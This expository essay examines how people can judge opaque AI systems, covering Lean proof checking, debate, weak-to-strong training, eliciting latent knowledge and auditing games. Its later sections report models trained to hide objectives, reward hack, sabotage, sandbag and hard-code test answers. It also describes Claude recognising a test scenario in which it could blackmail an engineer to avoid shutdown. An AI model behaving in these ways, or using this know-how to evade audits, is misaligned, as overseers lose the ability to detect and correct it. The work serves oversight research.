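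A team could keep its promise by marking only a few easy chemicals, so researchers would have to count how many it marked as well as how often the model was right. If the chemists marked 500 and the model was right on 450 of them, while the team with the training data marked 650 and the model was right on 585, both would have kept their promise with 90% accuracy. The second team's boundary would be more useful because it covers more chemicals. With 500 chemicals, luck can shift the measured accuracy by almost 3 percentage points either way, so small differences in accuracy between teams would mean little.

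If the team with the weights regularly kept the promise over a much larger set, or left out failures that the other teams' sets included, critics would have good evidence that drawing the boundary depends on knowing the mechanism. If it did no better, defenders would have evidence that knowledge of the target and the training is enough. Critics could still answer that current tools reveal too little about how a network works for that team to have understood the mechanism. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the trial with small models whose workings people understand.

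The trial should also include hospitals and weather, where conditions change in ways that chemicals don't. Even then, the results would cover only the kinds of change that happened during the trial. In 2019, a team predicting where a model of consumer demand would work could have studied shoppers, the data and every weight in the model, but it would still have needed to foresee the pandemic.

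## Checking answers from a system that knows more than its checkers

The second reply, that knowledge of the subject is enough, works only if judges can find the right answers without the model. They don't need to know the answers in advance, since forecasters can check a forecast by waiting a day. The reply fails when judges have no other way to answer a question, or when their own answers are less accurate than the model's.

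Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 X-rays as diseased or healthy and gets 900 right. A model gets 970 right, and its mistakes are independent of the panel's. They agree on 876 images (873 where both are right and 3 where both are wrong), so the panel scores the model at 87.6 per cent, although its true accuracy is 97 per cent. On the 124 images where they disagree, the model is right 97 times. Suppose a second model has learned to copy the panel, mistakes included. It is right only 90 per cent of the time, but the panel scores it at 100 per cent, so a panel relying on its own knowledge of lungs would choose the worse model.

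The doctors could solve this problem by finding a better test, such as growing bacteria from lung samples. For some questions, no better test exists or the better test is too expensive.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm an answer of 83 and 97 by multiplying them. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an opaque network that is usually wrong.

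Proof assistants extend this advantage to mathematics. Lean, the most widely used in recent AI work, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Once someone has written a theorem in Lean, a person or a model supplies a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The check does not depend on how the proof was found. For example, the kernel will accept that 36 is even if the code has established that 6 is even and that the square of every even number is even, but it will reject the step if the first fact is missing.

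People can therefore accept a theorem without following its proof. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had small doubts about one of his proofs. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified it "without fully understanding the proof". Machines now produce proofs that nobody could read. Anthropic describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its Claude models wrote in Lean in August 2026. It has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, relies on three standard axioms, and passed two independent checkers.

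On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take almost twelve years.

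The kernel is itself a program, so someone has to trust it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He would claim to know a result only after studying it and convincing himself. He is in a similar position to the doctor who relies on her hospital's approved list, but experts can read the whole kernel and explain why its rules are sound, which nobody can do for a large network.

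The kernel can also have bugs. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let a false theorem through. Developers reduce this risk by writing versions of the kernel in several programming languages, since the same mistake is unlikely to occur in each. This is Hacking's argument from two microscopes, and it has the same limit. The versions' coding errors are independent, but all the versions apply the same logical rules, so they would share any fault in those rules. Independence also helps less if a model is searching for whatever the checker will accept. The model might find a rare bug that no proof written in good faith would ever trigger, much as a search finds harmful changes to an image that scanner noise never produces.

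### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided a large test of this approach on 6 October 2026 by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts written mostly by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, from algebra to mathematical physics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. It also reports OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs could contain issues.

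OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen more to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

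Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is about 2.4 per cent, but this is not an error rate, because most of the others had not been thoroughly checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that his main worry is the more than half that lack Lean proofs, and that he wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Anyone judging the model by its record needs those failures too, because a model that solves 372 problems out of 400 deserves more trust on the next one than a model that solves 372 out of 4,000, unless the second can identify which of its attempts succeeded.

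Mathematicians could estimate the error rate without knowing anything about the model by checking a random sample of manuscripts completely. Roughly 400 manuscripts have no Lean code. If experts checked 60 of these and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent by the 3/n rule, or about 20 faulty manuscripts. This limit is optimistic because manuscripts in one family can share a mistake, as the three withdrawn ones did.

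Such a sample would take a lot of work to check because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The same mathematician asked ChatGPT, running an older model, about one of the prominent results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". A person who can't read the manuscript can't tell whether the older model found a mistake or failed to follow a correct argument.

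### What a checked proof establishes

The Lean code helps only if it states the theorem people care about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London argues in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that Lean code is an important signal, but that people must first run some tests on it if an AI wrote it. He noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

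He also counted 290 theorems with Lean code in the release and found that, for around 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem of the manuscript. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon who quotes this count, believes that the code for another prominent result in the release has the same gap. One of Buzzard's examples is a manuscript with a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the manuscript "came with Lean" could easily have thought that the computer had checked the conjecture.

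The kernel can't detect this kind of gap, because the code is a correct proof of something else. Definitions can hide a similar gap. If someone defined "solution" so strictly that nothing met the definition, Lean would accept a proof that every solution is smooth and also a proof that no solution is smooth. A person has to read and understand the statement and its definitions.

Some formal statements take more reading to check than others. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, which a schoolchild can understand, however long the proof. Statements from physics are harder. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework for particle physics, and presented this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects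 that the Lean proof establishes a weak kind of existence that the official description of the problem excludes unless someone also proves further properties. If the objection is right, Lean's kernel checked the proof correctly but the announcement was still misleading, in a way that only someone who knew the problem could have noticed.

The written proof may also differ from the checked one. As an elementary example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are false at x = 0, where the expression equals 1, the product equals −1 and the factor x − 1 is negative. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned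 a valid Lean proof. That proof establishes the theorem but doesn't make the written argument correct.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its Lean version. One lemma in the written proof bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean version uses five, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, both an estimate and its proof method differ. They attribute these differences to the way the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. This procedure doesn't reward keeping the original reasoning, and if the written proof contains a mistake, it even pushes the model to find a different proof.

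They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to build on a lemma from the written paper.

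Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computation could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because some cases are harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A mathematician can still check a particular translation, as they did. *Unit (2026)* proposes a new proof checker that would make such comparisons easier by matching each named notion and step in a detailed written proof with one declaration in the code, although people would still have to judge whether each declaration matches the text.

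DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two computer scientists who have opposed this kind of verification since 1979, make a more sweeping criticism in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and using it, and that mass-produced manuscripts exhaust the limited attention this requires. This is close to what Durán calls the social construction of reliability. It is a good argument about understanding, since nobody learns why primes behave as they do from seventeen million unread lines. It is weaker against the claim that the theorem is true, because the kernel checks proofs more carefully than most human readers do.

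Proof checking therefore gets round the objection by having people judge the reliability of the kernel and formal statement together, instead of the model's. Experts understand how the kernel works, and judges need only enough knowledge of the target to recognise the question in its formal statement, which is much less than they would need to answer it. But few questions can be checked this way. No kernel can determine whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a drug will be safe, because no set of axioms settles either.

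### Debate between models

When an answer has no short proof, people might still be able to judge an argument about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such a method in *AI safety via debate*:

1. A person asks a question that she cannot answer herself.
2. Two models, often copies of the same one, defend different answers.
3. They take turns to make short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
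4. The person reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Supporters of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the best strategy is to tell the truth. If so, the person needs to judge only the last point in dispute.

The motive comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can check a short proof, such as 83 × 97, can settle questions in a class called NP. But a strategy showing that White can force a win from some chess position within 40 moves would be far too long to write out, because with 30 possible moves each time there are about 10⁵⁹ sequences of moves. Two expert debaters can instead play the position, one defending the claim as White and the other trying to refute it as Black,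 and the judge only has to see who wins a single game of 40 moves. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In an early test, Irving and colleagues gave the judge, a simple image classifier, only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

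In 2024, Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. Model judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. Debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so part of the benefit came from evidence that was easy to check.

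Kenton and colleagues compared more kinds of task that year in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters' only advantage was ability. The second kind of task is the relevant one when a system knows more because it reasons better. Judges consistently did better with a debate than with a single adviser whom the researchers had assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

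People's existing opinions also affect how they judge. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants were about 10 per cent more accurate with two opposing advisers than with one, but those who already doubted mainstream science gained less. The researchers could score these judgements because scientists had already settled the claims, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with unsettled questions.

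A more basic difficulty is the obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step that neither debater can find. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a judge who checks one step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. A sound argument of the same length would look the same to the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover may then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the faulty step, because it can express a general doubt by lowering its probabilities.

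They prove that an honest debater can win this game without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the whole argument. An argument of 1,000 steps that all have to be right isn't stable. If the steps are independent and each is 99.9 per cent probable, the conclusion is only about 37 per cent probable (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but at 99.99 per cent per step it is about 90 per cent probable. Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this way, which is one reason to prefer a kernel for checking them.

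The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measures it with chess-style Elo ratings. In the chains it considers, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score ten points out of every eleven, the paper estimates that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. These estimates come from fitted curves in simple games, but they suggest that debate works less well as the gap widens, whereas Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way however capable its source.

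A judge can use debate without knowing how the debaters compute their answers, but needs a reason to think that they won't miss the same things. Two copies of one model share their training, and a mistake that both make will never come up in the debate. The judge can learn of this risk from knowing how the models were trained, but not from reading the transcript.

### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

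People can also train a model on cases they can check, however imperfectly, and hope that it does the right thing on the rest. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this by letting a small model play the part of the human. They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. This last score is the ceiling. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

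gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it. The measure can mislead when the gap is small. A supervisor at 78, a student at 79.2 and a ceiling at 80 also give 0.6, although the student gained only 1.2 points.

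A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned much about the task from its general training and needs the supervisor's labels mainly to identify the task. The student may ignore scattered mistakes in the labels, since no simple pattern fits them, but it can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues therefore added a training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers when they differ from the labels. With this term, a model at the level of GPT-4, supervised by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered close to 80 per cent of the gap on standard language tasks. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students trained in the ordinary way recovered only about a tenth.

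Later work found conditions that make the method less safe. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), report that students gain more when their supervisors' mistakes differ from their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. Yang and colleagues, in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), gave the student conflicting aims and found that it could behave well on cases its supervisor understood and badly on cases the supervisor didn't. The problem grew with the difference in ability between the two. Adding a model of intermediate strength as an extra teacher reduced the problem but did not remove it.

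All of these studies could measure the ceiling, which a real supervisor could not do. Burns and colleagues could calculate the gap only because they had correct labels for every test case. Like withholding strong storms from a weather model, this design tests the method where the truth is known and leaves people to assume that it will work the same way where the truth is unknown. Burns and colleagues give two reasons it might not. Human mistakes are common in the text that models learn from, so they may be much easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes are. Today's models have also probably been trained on human discussions of the tasks in the experiments, but there will be no such discussions for abilities that no human has.

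### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the worst case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a powerful model that controls the defences of a vault holding a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The model correctly predicts that the camera will show the diamond in place. Its internal state may also represent that the diamond has gone, but the owners see only the image.

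So the owners train a second network, the reporter, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. In a hard case, which they can't check, they would like it to tell them what the model knows. Two very different reporters would pass the training:

- The first translates the model's internal state into plain language, so it says that the diamond has gone.
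- The second works out what a human who saw the camera images would believe, and says that. It says that the diamond is there.

Where humans can establish the truth, their beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answer. The reporters differ only where humans would be fooled, and those are the cases the owners wanted a reporter for.

Both reporters have the same probability of answering any checkable case correctly, so the ratio used to compare the two X-ray classifiers is 1 here, and it is still 1 after a million cases. An owner who began by thinking the two reporters equally likely should still think so. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, because it needs a labelled sample and nobody can label the uncheckable cases. The scanner model was easier to catch because the hospitals had correct labels for the 100 images that revealed the problem.

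Knowing how the reporters were trained is no more useful than knowing the target. Like the ten retina models, the two reporters could differ only in their random starting values, and then nobody could tell them apart from the training records. The vault is therefore the best case for the critics of computational reliabilism, because the training version of the objection, which explained most of the published failures, isn't enough here.

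However, the argument assumes that the second reporter imitates human belief perfectly and that the labels are always right. If the labels contain human mistakes, the imitator will score higher than the honest reporter, because it will match the mistaken labels and the honest reporter will miss some of them. This happened with the panel that preferred the model that copied it. On the other hand, a real imitator might be imperfect. If the owners secretly put a pressure sensor under the diamond and used it to label some cases where the camera would have fooled them, they could detect a reporter that imitated someone watching the camera, but not one that imitated someone reading the sensor.

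It also assumes that what people can check is fixed. A proof that nobody could read became checkable once someone wrote it in Lean, and the pressure sensor makes some thefts checkable too. Each new method of checking reduces the number of questions on which the two reporters differ, although the most important questions may remain among them.

Most importantly, the argument shows only that the imitator is possible, not that training would produce it. Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and kept finding ways their proposals might fail. For example, preferring the simpler reporter fails if the model represents the world so differently from us that translating its state is more complicated than simulating a human. The weak-to-strong experiments are somewhat encouraging, since many students went beyond their supervisors' labels instead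 of copying them. But none reliably recovered the whole performance gap, and the students were not reading another model's internal state.

A defender of computational reliabilism can therefore accept the argument and still trust a reporter, if she has grounds to think that this kind of training usually produces the honest one. Those grounds could come from experiments on vaults where the researchers know the truth and the simulated owners don't. But she would be extrapolating from vaults that researchers understand to vaults that nobody does, and the experiments couldn't distinguish an honest reporter from one that had learned to imitate the researchers instead of the owners. To tell those two apart, she would have to look inside the reporter, since only the imitator has to contain a model of a human observer.

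## Auditing advanced models with and without access to their internals

Looking inside the reporter would help the vault's owners only if people can learn something useful from a network's internals. Researchers test this with auditing games, which resemble the proposed trial with X-ray classifiers. One group plants a fault in a model, and auditors try to find it. Some auditors can only question the model, while others can also see its training data, its weights or its activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The results include the faults that nobody finds, which are missing from the published failures.

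### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motive and not to reveal it. The motive was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how the scores are calculated. It produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors had to find the single motive behind all these habits, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams did so.

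Auditors might win such a game by knowing about the model's training or its mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some interpretability tools, which help people work out what happens inside a network, enabled auditors to win by helping them trace the odd habits back to the training data that caused them. The auditors used the model's internals mainly to search the data, which fits the training version of the objection better than the mechanism version.

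This method doesn't work when the data is unavailable. Anthropic adds that the harmful examples may be extremely rare, or that no particular examples may be responsible. It therefore tested whether auditors could win without the data, using a tool that turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. The tool uses two extra copies of the model. One writes a text about an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, for example, the text showed that it had already planned to end a line with "rabbit".

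Without seeing the training data, auditors found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with this tool and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is evidence that the mechanism can contribute something by itself, but a 15 per cent success rate is of little use to someone who wants to clear a model. Suppose a certifier thinks a model is as likely as not to have such a motive. The audit misses an existing motive 85 per cent of the time, and a careful auditor never reports one that isn't there. An audit that finds nothing therefore lowers the probability of a hidden motive only from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent (0.85 / 1.85).

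Anthropic's researchers have also automated the auditing. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools won the same game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

### Comparing tools on many planted behaviours

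A tool that finds one planted motive may fail on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, trained to have one of 14 behaviours. Some copies flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally. The team instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, with one model for each combination.

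The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
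| Many generated prompts for the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to activations. In each, a helper model writes a large variety of prompts and the auditor reads how the target responds. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

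Internal tools helped with only some models. Among models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions, the five internal tools succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Among models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rates were 34.4 and 33.5 per cent. With the stronger training, auditors with internal tools did worse than auditors who could only chat, by 3.5 percentage points on the document models and 3.8 on the conversation models.

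Training mattered as well as behaviour, because the best tools worked partly by recovering traces of the training data. Asking the target to continue a text was most effective on models that had learned from documents, where it reached 86.6 per cent with the milder training. Chat rarely exposed the behaviour of praising only Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped. But when the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included such users. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The auditor learned about the training from outputs alone, which a computational reliabilist can welcome.

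Internal evidence was most useful for suggesting what to test. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Auditors who could only chat with the model found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts. Others had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can label. It showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, so they asked the model about AI policy and found the bias in 8 attempts. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, raised this to 14. But two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15, so auditors could also get the idea of asking about AI policy without access to the model's internals.

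A tool can also provide the right evidence without leading the auditor to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but finding it among many possible ones is hard. The hypothesis version of the objection is based on the same difficulty, which access to a model's internals does not remove.

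Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the auditor was not penalised for wrong guesses, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead someone to find fault with a sound model.

### When questions are enough

Auditors who can only query a model have done best on clinical models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency. They made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. Some flaws lowered the predicted risk for a group of patients, so that someone with a 50 per cent chance of dying would appear to have a 27 per cent chance. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

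OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could only send invented patients to the model and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect, so GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws without using a language model.

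These results are weaker evidence than they seem that auditors don't need to look inside a model, because the auditors had a good deal of help. The people who wrote the script knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra named them. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what a language model would find without being told the kind of flaw. The models also had only 25 named inputs, which the auditors could vary as they liked, as a doctor could have done with the asthma model's 46 features.

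Liu and Yang also let GPT-6 Astra see the weights of two networks. This hardly improved its descriptions of them, raising R² from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 would mean that a description reproduced the network's predictions perfectly. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this doesn't show whether seeing the weights helps to find one. Their earlier work with simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), is more relevant. In it, language models that could run calculations audited networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well with and without seeing the weights. Large language models have billions of weights and accept any text as input, so this result may not carry over to them.

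An accurate description of a model doesn't show that the model is right, either. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, and only 68 (11 per cent) held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for random pairs of inputs with random directions. Someone who knew exactly what a model computes would still need to check it against patient data to judge its reliability.

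### What internal evidence can add

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied auditors who see only a few of a model's answers. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car with ten listed features. Each rule used one to four of the features. An auditing agent saw a model's answers to ten cases and had to predict its answers to 90 others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

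Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' explanations, training some to give the true reason for each answer, some to give no reason, and some to give a false reason that mentioned other features. The table shows how many of the models' answers the agents predicted correctly.

| Evidence | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten answers and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
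| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten answers and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Ten answers and the assumption that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons was the best method when the reasons were true and the worst when they were false. Relevance patching, which uses the network's internals to estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer, helped in every case. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model explains itself truthfully therefore has a reason to want internal evidence.

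The last row of the table shows a simple program that doesn't look at the models' internals. It assumes that the hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and takes a vote among trees that fit the ten answers. When the models gave false reasons, the program did almost as well as relevance patching. When they gave none, it gained a little under half as much as relevance patching. The form of the rule comes from how Zhong and colleagues made the models, so knowledge of the training again provided much of the benefit that people might expect only from knowledge of the mechanism.

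Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the auditor already has from the case itself, the earlier answers and the model's stated reasons. If I is 0.02 (in nats, a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool adds nothing, so internal evidence helps a perfect reasoner only when the answers leave the model's answer to the new case uncertain. In the experiment, when the models gave no reasons, relevance patching led by about 10 points if agents saw three answers and by 4.7 if they saw ten. The lead shrank further with more answers.

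This limit explains why weights might add little for a clinical model that an auditor can query thousands of times. However, it assumes that the auditor makes the best possible use of the evidence, and real auditors aren't perfect reasoners. A tool can help them notice something that the answers already implied. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, relevance patching was much better at showing which features mattered than at predicting answers. A score for naming the right features, which penalises both missed and wrongly named ones, rose from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The agents still had to find out how the model used those features, such as the price above which it answered no.

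### Sound models and false alarms

A certifier also has to recognise a sound model, and audits that include sound models give mixed results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two sound ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

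*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, set the harder task of detecting sandbagging, which means hiding one's abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and an auditing team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three sound models. Calling all five models sound would have been right about three. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, the auditors classified two correctly.

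The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts because they correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tests. But they also gave false alarms on sound models, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them. Taylor and colleagues warn that work by one team on a handful of models can't establish reliable detection rates. Still, the result shows that auditors can have useful internal evidence without knowing how much weight to give it, a difficulty critics also raise about external indicators.

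False alarms were also common in Liu and Yang's study. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. Most of the reported problems that failed Liu and Yang's check were real but small, such as minor steps in the predicted risk. Another program could test each report by querying the model again, so an auditor doesn't need the weights to discard any that fail.

### When a model recognises a test

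Anyone who judges a model from behavioural evidence assumes that it behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the test cases are no longer the random sample that the 3/n rule needs. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would both pass, so passing doesn't help distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is 1). The two reporters in the diamond example pose a similar problem, but they differ in cases people can't check, whereas these models differ in use.

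Anthropic has measured how often its models seem to recognise tests. Some Claude models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they may also represent this suspicion internally without writing it. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail him, the texts from the natural language autoencoder included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing similar.

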